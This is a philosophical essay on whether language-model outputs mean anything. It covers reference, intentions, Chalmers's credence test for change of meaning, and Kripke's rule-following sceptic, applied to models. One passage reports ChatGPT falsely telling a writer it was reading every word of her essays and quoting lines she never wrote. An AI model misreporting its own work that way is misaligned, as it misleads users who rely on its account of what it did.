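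Ruth Millikan's theory reaches a similar result without a chain of intentions. On her view, words and sentence forms are conventional devices that people keep reproducing because of what the devices do. A declarative sentence, for example, has the function of producing a belief in the hearer. A device is about something when it performs its function through a mapping between its form and how things are. Grindrod (2024) applies this theory to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), he argues that models produce words by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and states of affairs outside them, so their words have truth-conditions. The overview adds that the theory is neutral about whether a model performs the mapping intentionally, and so gives no reason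 to credit the model with a mind.

Grindrod's argument thus depends on an empirical premise about what goes on inside models, whereas Koch's depends on a claim about training. Koch's claim could be true and Grindrod's premise false, since a model might have learned a name from good sources and still have no internal state that maps onto the name's bearer.

### Copies, and names without a history

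Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much we can explain by treating models as a kind of photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare falls out of a book and into a malfunctioning copier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this *derivative* reference because it depends on what the original inscription refers to. They reserve *basic* reference for inscriptions by beings with beliefs, desires and intentions.

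Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Suppose a program copies single words at random from human texts. If the result reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole is meaningless, though each word may keep its meaning. Now suppose another program takes a human sentence and swaps one name for another, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They count this sentence as false and therefore meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

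On one account, the relevant feature for language models is intelligibility. Grammar isn't enough, since a grammatical string can be nonsense. If a model produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, then its new sentences can inherit their meaning as a whole. A rough test of this dependence is whether a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, as it presumably would. On this account, a model's sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no mind and isn't a member of our linguistic community.

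Names that a model makes up are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so the model can't have copied the reference. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, so the things named would also be new. They expected models to manage this but hadn't established that models do so reliably.

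Perhaps the reference comes from some human being other than the writers of the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who give feedback.** Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that human feedback supplies a standard of correctness that connects a model's words to the world. But models without this training also produce what looks like meaningful text.
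- **The designers.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. Wheeler derives the reference of a model's words from designers' intentions in this way. But suppose that one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's words meant anything.
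- **The user.** Whoever wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to whomever the description fits. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- **The reader.** Perhaps text means what readers would take it to mean. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it has to explain why a sentence that the wind blows into sand means nothing when readers find it just as intelligible.

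Designers' intentions may be too general to fix what a chatbot's words mean. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) contrasts chatbots with older programs that turn weather data into written forecasts. Engineers built those programs to express particular information in particular words, but nobody at OpenAI decided that "Marion Starlight" should stand for Robespierre, or that a given "it" should refer to a given essay. This is a better objection to relying on designers' intentions than the objection that the same output could then mean different things in different systems. There is nothing odd about a string of lights being a signal in one building and a decoration in another.

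Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a simpler explanation is that the model *intended* the name for Robespierre. This would explain both what it wrote and how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. So anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. The argument depends on interpretationism being at least somewhat plausible, and on what the model would say in other cases. A profile is therefore most useful for an invented name, which has almost no history to consult.

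### The case that model outputs mean nothing

All these accounts assume that the text a model produces means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* because they think models lack the intentions that give words their literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with a speaker, Sita, who mistakes a cricket bat for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, and they naturally take her to have said that a cricket bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would nevertheless judge that what she said is false. If so, the meaning of her word depends on what she intended, even when every listener has good reason to interpret her otherwise. The two also observe that if Sita couldn't tell which kind of bat it was, it would be strange for her to assert the sentence.

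The same goes for pronouns and for words that depend on context. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If Sita calls Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, "quite tall," she is right if she means for his age and wrong if she means for a human being. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention settles which reading is right, so when a model produces such a sentence and no earlier prompt settles the reading, there is no fact about which one is right.

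They then extend the point to every word. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and people could have adopted countless conventions for using them. A speaker has to pick one set. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which she is speaking. Convention alone can't determine this, but it limits what she can intend. She can't seriously intend the British meaning among Canadians who have no way of knowing that she does.

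These intentions needn't be conscious or sophisticated. In Sita's case it's enough that she has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and that the first led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models have nothing comparable:

- A model's software first cuts text into common strings of characters, which often don't correspond to meaningful units.
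- "Bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its input marks the data as language.
- Training teaches the network to predict tokens, so if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next one.

They also have a reply to the externalists. Kripke wrote that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark has not kept the reference. So a history of use isn't enough by Kripke's own standard. Shared names raise another problem, since millions of people are called Muhammad. If a model's use of the name referred to whichever bearer was the main source of its information, then it might be referring to a famous boxer when it discusses some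 other Muhammad's credit score.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models have inferential meaning. They argue that a model's use of "and" may follow the usual rules, but so does an electrical circuit that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. The rules amount to conjunction only if the expressions on either side of "and" can already be true or false. Søgaard suspects that people who say models have no semantics would, if pressed, accept that models have inferential meaning, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject that claim as well.

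Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbot text seems meaningful, and people learn things from it, because readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced it. If we ask which mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, we take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the reply relevant and probably true. They call this *ersatz meaning*. It can be very useful, and it explains how we read chatbot text without assuming anything about the model.

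Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence about how models work is the weakest part of their argument. The network computes a representation of "bat" that varies with the surrounding text, as it does for "play", even though the code for "bat" is the same in every sentence when it enters the network. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to support the claim that such networks distinguish fine-grained senses of a word. The argument from token prediction also looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still insist that an internal state which separates two senses of "bat" need not *mean* either kind of bat, since people could interpret the state in many ways. This objection is harder to answer, but it does not depend on the details they list about how models work.

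### Meaning without the speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and other philosophers reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of people as well. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She loses the point because what she said is false. The word "rats" still meant rats, even though she didn't intend to use it. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say she followed his instructions.

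If intention doesn't determine which word a speaker has used, something else must. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment came from Arabic through French, and the one for a noise goes back to Middle English. In psychologists' models of speech, a speaker's mental dictionary has a separate entry for each. An idea activates several entries, and the most active one shapes what she says. Stone and Stojnić hold that she has used the word that this entry stands for, and that the entry stands for that word because a causal history connects it to the word's coining. The word then carries its ordinary meaning.

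They think language models do something similar. During training, the representations of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those near "din" and "banging", because separating them improves the model's predictions. These representations later affect which words the model produces. So a model, unlike the wind in the sand, selects words that it acquired from human text. They also say that a model only has to act in accordance with conventions, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

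Pronouns need separate treatment, since a dictionary entry for "she" doesn't identify the person meant. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of the language settle this too. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and Stanley if the two halves describe similar acts. The rule is hard to override. They report that people find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships *her*" wrong, even though "her" could sensibly mean only Thatcher. This is good evidence that grammar constrains pronouns more than one might expect. It's less clear that grammar always determines what a pronoun refers to, and the case of the red glasses still needs an explanation of what makes one reading right.

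The two sides are closer on "bat" than their conclusions suggest. Sita intended to talk about the animal and also selected the dictionary entry for the animal, so both accounts make her remark false. The accounts differ on the slip with "rats", where the speaker selects a word she didn't intend. That case favours Stone and Stojnić. Their opponents could reply that the contestant at least intended to speak English, and that this general intention gives her accidental word its meaning. Yet the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are just connections between internal representations and what a speaker says, which is similar to selecting an entry. The two sides still disagree about whether the states inside a model are the right kind of representations.

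"Marion Starlight" is a harder case for Stone and Stojnić. They imagine a friend who invents the name for another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but gets the facts wrong and describes Robespierre. They think the text is still about Robespierre. Many followers of Kripke would say it is a false description of Barras, much as Luke's sentence is a false description of Peano. If Kripke's followers are right, the facts that fit a new name don't settle its reference, and it isn't obvious what else could settle it for a model with no intentions.

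Stone and Stojnić claim that a chatbot's sentences have meaning, but they don't claim that the chatbot itself *means* what those sentences mean. On their view, even a program that stitches together passages from human writing could produce meaningful text. This matters to them mainly because it lets us criticise chatbots. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. We naturally complain that the reply was false, but text that means nothing can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was false only on the meaning we pretend it has. That is awkward, but we do say similar things about characters in novels.

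### The same answers about different things

If history matters to reference, two models with the same profile could refer to different things. Suppose a company trains two copies of a model, each on the records of a different hospital. By coincidence, the records match word for word, and each hospital has a "Patient 12" whose notes mention an allergy to penicillin. If the company trains both copies in the same way, they end up with the same weights and respond alike to every prompt. Asked about Patient 12, each produces "Patient 12 is allergic to penicillin." On the chain view, the two sentences are about different people. If only the first hospital's doctors were wrong about the allergy, only the first model's sentence is false.

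Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a more drastic case, in which a community speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its members had produced the same strings of text as we have, a model trained on their text would learn the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this case against Lederman and Mahowald, to argue that models respond to statistical patterns in text and not to its intelligibility. Anyone who thinks a model's words inherit their meaning from its training text can also conclude that the words produced by the same weights could have meant quite different things.

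Søgaard thinks it is sometimes absurd to make meaning depend on a model's history. He objects to the view that only human feedback gives a model reference. If a model were already so good that the feedback changed none of its weights, it would still gain reference on this view, while an identical model that skipped the process would have none. Since people constantly copy and back up models, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, purely because of their past.

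This objection has less force against the chain view. A copy of the first hospital's model derives from the same training text as the original, so its words keep their reference. The two hospitals' models both refer, but to different things. There is nothing absurd about this, just as two identical notes that say "The key is under the mat" can be about different keys. Søgaard would have to accept something similar, since he thinks that chains of communication fix the reference of names.

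Chalmers could say that "Patient 12" has the same primary intension for both models, if both are disposed to apply it to whichever patient their records describe. Even so, questioning the models would never show which patient either refers to. If an investigator asked which hospital the records came from, both would give the same answer, so she would have to find out from the company.

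## Telling what a term means from what its user believes

Karl sees a fox in dim light and calls it "Hund". He may mean *dog* by the word and have mistaken the fox for a dog. Or he may recognize the fox and use "Hund" for both foxes and dogs. What he says depends on both what the word means to him and what he believes about the animal, so more than one combination of meaning and belief could explain it.

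Collecting more answers doesn't remove the difficulty of telling meaning from belief. Topey points out in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms* that even a complete record of how confident someone is in every sentence fits many different pairings of meanings with beliefs. Inferring meanings from such a record therefore requires a way to decide how much of it is due to belief.

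### Chisholm's objection and Carnap's reply

Roderick Chisholm objected in 1955 that Carnap's definition overlooks how a speaker's willingness to apply a word to a thing depends on what he takes the thing to be. If Karl is willing to call the fox "Hund", then *dog* can't be the intension of his word under the definition, even if that is what he means.

The natural repair is to say that Karl applies "Hund" to a thing if and only if he *believes* that it is a dog. This handles the fox case correctly, but Carnap wanted to explain meaning through responses that a linguist can observe, and a belief isn't one. The linguist could most easily find out whether Karl believes the animal is a dog by asking him, but can't understand the reply without knowing what Karl's words mean.

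Carnap answered in the same year in "On Some Concepts of Pragmatics". He accepted that an account of intension has to include belief, and stopped trying to define either by behaviour. He proposed treating both as theoretical concepts, much as physicists treat the concept of an electron. A theory would connect meaning and belief to each other and, at some points, to what people say and do. For example, if Karl means *dog* by "Hund" and believes that the animal in front of him is a dog, he will normally accept the sentence "Das ist ein Hund".

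The linguist can still gather evidence by showing Karl the animal in daylight, or telling him that it is a fox, and asking again. But each answer tests her hypotheses about his words and his beliefs together, so if an answer surprises her, she may revise either one. If Karl still says "Hund" after hearing that the animal is a fox, he may use the word for foxes, or he may think that foxes are a breed of dog. On Carnap's reply, the profile is still evidence of meaning, but a word's meaning can no longer be defined simply as the disposition to apply it.

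### Giving a sentence up

The same problem arises when a speaker's answers change. Quine held that any sentence can be revised, even a law of logic such as the law of excluded middle, on which every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. Some had proposed dropping this law to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine asked how that change would differ in principle from the shift from Newton's physics to Einstein's.

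If the sentences that are true by meaning alone are those that nobody could ever have reason to give up, then on Quine's view there aren't any. Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in 1956 that people can give up a sentence either by deciding that it was false or by starting to use its words differently. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, we would stop accepting "All bachelors are unmarried", but that would give us no reason to doubt the claim we now use it to make.

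Quine can ask how anyone could tell a change of mind from a change of meaning. On Topey's reading, Quine's argument depends mostly on this question, because his other premises are modest. He claimed only that we can keep or give up any sentence without contradicting our experience, not that doing so would always be reasonable. In a later book with Joseph Ullian, he granted that holding on to a hypothesis sometimes "requires madness". These premises are hard to dispute, so a defender of meaning needs a principled way to distinguish the two kinds of change.

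### Chalmers's test

Chalmers first proposed the test he drew from Carnap, which is based on what a speaker would have said about a case before it came up. In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, he admits that this test takes for granted the meanings of the words describing the case, and that its idealised form may rely on the a priori. He therefore offers another test that uses only ideas from probability theory.

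A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Write cr(S) for someone's credence in a sentence S, and cr(S | E) for her credence in S on the supposition that E. According to a standard rule called *conditionalisation*, someone who learns E and nothing else should become exactly as confident in S as she previously was on the supposition that E. The rule only makes sense if S still says the same thing afterwards, so Chalmers states it with that condition included:

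If a thinker is fully rational, learns exactly E between times 1 and 2, and S does not change its content, then cr₂(S) = cr₁(S | E).

So if the two credences differ, at least one of the conditions has failed. We can apply this to a case from Putnam, which Chalmers's teaching notes, *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, also discuss. Let S be "All cats are animals", and let E be "Scientists have reported that the furry creatures in our houses are robots controlled from Mars". The numbers in this example are invented.

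In January, Anna's credence in S given E is 0.9. If the creatures in our houses turned out to be robots, she thinks, they wouldn't be cats. In February she learns E, and her credence in S drops to 0.2. She now says that the town is full of cats and that they are probably robots. By the rule, her credence should have been 0.9. A theorist who uses Chalmers's test has three diagnoses to choose from:

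- Anna learned something relevant besides E.
- She reasoned badly, in January or in February.
- S has changed its content, probably because "cat" has changed its meaning.

If we stipulate that Anna learned only E and reasoned perfectly, only the third is left, and it also explains the numbers. Suppose that in January she used "cat" only for a kind of animal, and in February she uses it for whatever furry creatures of that shape live in our houses. Let p be what S meant in January and q what it means in February. Her credence given E may have been 0.9 for p and 0.2 for q all along. In that case she updated correctly on both, and her confidence in the sentence fell only because its meaning changed from p to q.

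If her credence in S given E had been 0.2 in January, the fall in February would have been an ordinary change of mind. Chalmers calls a judgement *prefigured* if the thinker was already disposed to make it, and *postfigured* otherwise. Putnam thought we would call the robots cats, which suggests that for most of us the judgement is prefigured. If so, "All cats are animals" was never a priori in the strong sense that concerns Chalmers.

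The test can miss changes of meaning. Topey imagines that "equilateral" comes to mean *equiangular*. Both before and after the change, someone who knows geometry is certain that all equilateral triangles are equiangular, so her credences stay the same even though the word's meaning has changed. This matters little for Chalmers's purpose, which is to show that some changes in credence make sense only if there is such a thing as meaning.

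### Whether any sentence survives all evidence

To show that every sentence is open to revision without a change of meaning, Quine would need to show that for every S there is some E on which a rational thinker's credence in S is low. Chalmers doubts that anyone has shown this. As a counterexample he offers long conditionals of the form "if D, then S", where D describes a whole scenario, including all the thinker's evidence, and makes S very probable. Such a conditional is false only if D is true and S false, so:

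cr(if D, then S | E) = [1 − cr(D | E)] + cr(D | E) × cr(S | D and E)

The credence stays high whatever E is. Since D specifies all the evidence, it either includes E or excludes it. If D excludes E, then cr(D | E) is 0 and the total is 1. If D includes E, adding E to D changes nothing, so cr(S | D and E) equals cr(S | D). For example, if cr(S | D) is 0.95 and cr(D | E) is 0.3, the total is 0.7 + 0.285, or 0.985.

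Topey objects that the calculation assumes a rational thinker gives credence 1 to anything that follows logically from what she is supposing, a rule that a Quinean would reject. A theorem of logic follows without any suppositions, so she must be certain of it from the start, and conditionalisation can never lower a credence of 1. But Quineans think that evidence could one day give us reason to change our logic. Chalmers's argument therefore assumes what he needed to prove, that some sentences are immune to revision, though it may well persuade people who already agree with him about logic.

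### Learning how other people use the word

Heck, in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, argues that the test for constant meaning does not significantly advance the debate. The test is whether a person's later credences match her earlier conditional ones. Suppose a sentence S is analytic when nobody could rationally reject it without a change of meaning. Under the test, S is then analytic for someone if she is nearly certain of it and there is no evidence E on which her present credence in S is low. This definition depends only on her present credences, and Quine always claimed that there is such an E.

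Heck also gives an example in which you find that most people reject "All bachelors are unmarried", because they use "bachelor" for any man who isn't in a relationship that both partners regard as exclusive. Several dictionaries agree with them. It would then be reasonable for you to reject the sentence. You can see that now, before any of this has happened, so your present credence in the sentence given that evidence is low. By Chalmers's test, then, rejecting the sentence would involve no change of meaning, and the sentence is not analytic for you.

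Heck considers the objection that this evidence is about the word "bachelor" and not about bachelors, and replies that it relies on a distinction the test was supposed to supply. If we already knew which facts fix a word's meaning, we could tell without the test when the meaning had changed.

Chalmers accepts much of this. In his later book he allows that someone may know the definition of "bachelor" and still defer to the community about it, and that "Bachelors are unmarried men" is then not a priori for her. He thinks he wouldn't defer about "and" himself. Heck calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because Quine cared whether analytic connections involving words such as "water" and "know" could be of serious use in philosophy, not whether a few analytic truths survive.

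The word "marriage" shows why this question matters outside philosophy. Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary defined marriage as a legal union of a man and a woman for life. To decide whether supporters of same-sex marriage changed the word's meaning or disagreed with Webster about marriage, under Chalmers's method we would ask what an ideally rational Webster would have said if he had known everything that happened later. Heck argues that we can't work that out without first settling moral, political and perhaps religious questions, so the test gives us no independent help with the case.

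### Foreseeing a change of meaning

Topey asks whether Anna could have been rational throughout. Suppose evidence can make it reasonable to change what we mean by a word. If several thousand English speakers told Topey that not all vixens are foxes, he would have good reason to think he was using "vixen" differently from everyone else, and to change his use to match theirs. Because he can foresee this, he should reject "All vixens are foxes" even when he merely *supposes* that thousands of speakers deny it.

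Now apply this to Anna. There are two ways to work out her credence in S given E in January:

- Keep the meaning she gives the sentence in January. S then says p, and the answer is 0.9.
- Use the meaning the sentence *ought* to have if E is true. If E is a good reason to widen "cat", S then says q, and the answer is 0.2.

Topey thinks Quineans should choose the second. If the new meaning is reasonable, Anna should have had a credence of 0.2 in January, and her later credence would have matched it. If it isn't reasonable, she made a mistake in February. Either way, a fully rational thinker never breaks the rule, so Chalmers can't argue that we need the notion of meaning to explain cases in which one does.

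Chalmers could require the first calculation by telling Anna to suppose E but keep using "cat" as she does now. Someone who accepts that words have meanings can make sense of this instruction, but a Quinean would ask what counts as using the word in the same way, which is what the test was meant to establish. Topey is inclined to think that the notion of meaning is legitimate, but he concludes that its defenders need a different argument.

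### Changes that come with practice

The test also assumes that a fully rational thinker who breaks the rule must have changed her concept. Rupert (2016) denies this in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*. He holds that everyday dealings with people and objects keep adjusting how we apply our concepts, mostly without our noticing. Two people may give different verdicts on a difficult case because their experiences differed slightly, even though each had enough experience to learn the word "know". He takes this idea from Timothy Williamson, and argues that one person's verdict may shift over the years in the same way.

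Rupert holds that a thinker could read a full description of her future life and still not see that she would come to reject a claim she now accepts. She could reject it without reasoning badly or changing what she means. He restricts this view to philosophical claims, such as those about causation, knowledge and responsibility, and leaves open whether parts of logic and mathematics are beyond revision.

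Chalmers could count every such shift as a change of concept. Rupert is willing to redescribe his cases that way, but thinks concepts would then be too short-lived to be of much interest. If conditional credences help determine which concept someone has, the problem of holism returns, and each of us goes through many concepts without noticing. Aristotle thought water was a basic form of matter, and we still want to say he was wrong about water rather than right about something else.

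The fall in Anna's credence from 0.9 to 0.2 therefore has a fourth possible explanation, that practice has altered her judgement. In any actual case, this would be hard to distinguish from a change of meaning. Rupert's account needs a way to tell when a concept has stayed the same, and a record of credences won't provide one.

### Ball's Quinean thinker

Heck's bachelor example concerns one word. In *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning*, Ball considers someone who would accept correction about any word. He calls her a Quinean thinker and uses her to argue against Chalmers's claim that primary intensions explain why "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is not.

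1. On Chalmers's account, a sentence is trivial for a thinker if and only if its primary intension is true at every scenario, which is to say that the sentence is a priori for her.
2. If she defers to others about a word, there are scenarios in which the experts use it in a way that makes her sentence false, and on reflection she would reject the sentence there.
3. There could be a rational thinker who defers about all her words, including "is" and "if".
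4. No sentence is a priori for her. Even "Hesperus is Hesperus" is false at some scenario, for instance one in which experts tell her that "is" in this sense applies only to medium-sized objects and never to planets.
5. She would still take "Hesperus is Hesperus" for granted and be surprised to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus.
6. So being a priori is not what makes a sentence trivial for her.

Chalmers might answer that he wants to explain how we think, so what an imaginary person would do doesn't matter. Ball replies that we are already Quinean thinkers, or very nearly. Before he wrote the paper, he knew that 1 is not a prime number, but he looked it up anyway and was prepared to find that he was wrong. Philosophers have repeated for decades that arthritis occurs only in joints, but Ball reports that rheumatoid arthritis can spread beyond them. If a slight increase in our willingness to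 defer would leave nothing a priori and change nothing about what we find obvious, then apriority doesn't explain why we find things obvious. Ball compares that explanation to saying that a stone fell because it was igneous.

The third step requires only that deferring about "is" be rationally *permissible*, though the strangeness of doing so may make this step seem the weakest. Chalmers already lets deference about other words survive ideal reflection, so it would be hard for him to rule it out here without a separate argument. He could also say that everyone has a second, private concept of identity that doesn't involve deference. Perhaps many of us do, but nothing seems to guarantee that every rational person does.

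Another option is to ignore scenarios in which the thinker is wrong about how her community uses words. "Hesperus is Hesperus" would then be true at every remaining scenario, but so would "My community uses 'arthritis' for a disease", which is an empirical fact. The mistaken belief that Burge's patient has about arthritis would also become trivially true for him.

A better answer is to compare the names rather than whole sentences. Ball grants that the Quinean thinker's words have primary intensions. Both occurrences of "Hesperus" in "Hesperus is Hesperus" pick out the same thing at every scenario, whatever the experts there say about "is", but "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" pick out different things at some scenarios. So the intensions still distinguish "Hesperus is Hesperus" from "Hesperus is Phosphorus", even though neither sentence is a priori. Comparing the names also distinguishes the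 stargazer's two arguments about moons, which contain the same logical words and differ only in whether the name is repeated.

This saves much of Chalmers's explanation, but it has to assume that two uses of a name belong together. Ball once believed that Barry Smith was an ontologist in Buffalo and that Barry Smith was a philosopher of mind in London. He was ready to conclude that one man was both, until he decided that nobody could have had two such careers. The inference had looked obvious because he was treating the two uses of "Barry Smith" as one name, which is a fact about the name's role in his thinking. So primary intensions can identify what is trivial for the Quinean thinker only with help from cognitive role.

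### A model that changes its answer

In a hypothetical experiment, an experimenter asks a language model whether all cats are animals. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the question begins "Suppose that scientists have reported that the furry creatures in our houses are robots", but only 0.2 when the question follows a news article announcing the discovery.

These numbers match Anna's, but the model's weights haven't changed, and both answers were already part of its profile. If the meaning of "cat" is the whole profile, then the word's meaning hasn't changed. But if each use of a word has its own meaning, we can say that the article gave "cat" a new one for the rest of the conversation.

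The article may also have contained information that the supposition didn't. If the headline was "Cats are robots", it showed how journalists use the word "cat" as well as reporting what is in our houses. The experimenter could rewrite the article without the word "cat" and ask again. If the probability goes back up to 0.9, the journalists' wording had probably changed the answer. Even then, the probability of the answer "yes" may not be a credence, since it may vary with phrasing that has nothing to do with cats.

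Now suppose the developers train the model further on many such articles, and afterwards it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 with no article in the prompt. This time the weights have changed, so the profile has too. If the developers kept the old weights, the experimenter can question the earlier version again, which she could never do with Anna. She can put the facts from the articles in its prompt and see how it responds.

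| Old model, given the facts in its prompt | Chalmers's test suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" at about 0.2 | The new model has learned something and means the same by "cat" | The old model was already prepared to change its use of the word, as Topey says a rational thinker should be |
| "Yes" at about 0.9 | "Cat" has changed its meaning, if both versions reason well | Poor reasoning, a shift in judgement of Rupert's kind, or training that taught the model more than those facts |

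The last possibility is serious because further training rarely teaches a model only one fact. It may also teach the model to write like a journalist or to agree with whoever wrote the prompt. Chalmers's test requires that the thinker learned exactly E. He can stipulate this for Fred, but an experimenter would have to establish it for the model, for example by training other copies of the old model on articles that have the same style and wording but report different discoveries.

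## Whether any set of responses singles out one meaning

Suppose an experimenter has 50 yes-or-no cases for the word "cat" and asks a model about 20 of them. Whatever the model answers, there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible sets of answers to the other 30. Each further answer halves that number, so the experimenter needs all 30 to get down to one. If the model may also abstain, as Carnap's robot could, 3³⁰ (about 206 trillion) possible sets remain after the first 20 answers.

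Most of those profiles are silly, and every science has to generalise from samples. But some philosophers think that even a complete set of answers would not settle what a word means. Kripke's argument is that the answers would not settle which rule is being followed, and an argument from Quine and Putnam is that they would not settle which things the words stand for.

### Plus and quus

Kripke set out his argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as a reading of Wittgenstein and without endorsing it. Imagine that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she is using "plus" as she always has, she should have said 5, because what she used to mean by "plus" was *quus*:

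- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past sums fit both functions. She once added 20 and 30, for example, and the answer is 50 either way.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. He wants to know what fact made Jones's word stand for *plus*. He also grants that she remembers everything she has ever done or thought. If she still can't point to a fact that rules out quus, he concludes that there is no such fact.

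The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that Kripke considers and rejects. One is that Jones learned to add x and y by counting out x marbles and then y marbles, putting the two heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two others if either had 57 or more marbles. The sceptic can give the same kind of reply to any rule for applying a rule.

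### Three complaints about dispositions

Carnap would answer that Jones meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. Kripke has three objections to this answer.

The *finitude* complaint is that Jones has only finitely many dispositions, while addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. Some numbers are so long that she would die before finishing reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, and everything Jones is disposed to say will then fit both.

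The *error* complaint is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who never carries when he adds. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, and gets 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function that adds each column and drops the carry, and 28 is its correct value. But we want to say that Smith means plus and got the sum wrong.

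According to the *normativity* complaint, if Jones means plus, she *should* answer 125, whatever she would answer. Boghossian (1989) writes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that being disposed to give an answer "implies at most that one will, not that one should". Kripke thought that almost all objections to the dispositional account came down to this one.

Philosophers disagree about whether a word's meaning prescribes how speakers should use it. Hattiangadi, who with Schoubye denies that models' outputs mean anything, is among those who argue that it doesn't. Boghossian makes a weaker claim, which hardly anyone rejects, that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, so that "green" applies correctly to green things and not to others. On this version, the normativity complaint is close to the error complaint, since both concern how a speaker's dispositions could make some of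 her answers right and others wrong.

### A model's complete profile

A language model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Nobody could run them all, as there are only around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. But the list is finite, and the weights determine how the model responds to each prompt on it. Kripke said we have no idea what a person would answer if she had a vastly bigger brain and a much longer life, since she might go mad or start to quadd. We don't need to speculate like this about the prompts on the model's list.

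This weakens the finitude complaint without removing it. Even a model that never made a mistake would have a profile that fitted both addition and a function that matches addition for every pair of numerals that fits in a prompt but gives 5 for all other pairs. Boghossian points out that other words also have endlessly many correct applications. "Horse", for instance, applies to horses on Alpha Centauri. But the investigator can put only finitely many descriptions of horses to the model, and she can at least know what it would say about all of those.

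The complaint about error is as strong as before. A complete table of the model's answers includes its mistakes without marking them as mistakes, and the model makes them on prompts far shorter than the longest it can take. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths used in training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six published remedies they examined improved results on longer numbers, some considerably, but none prevented the collapse.

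In another test, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero. Both models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, which might manage far longer sums.

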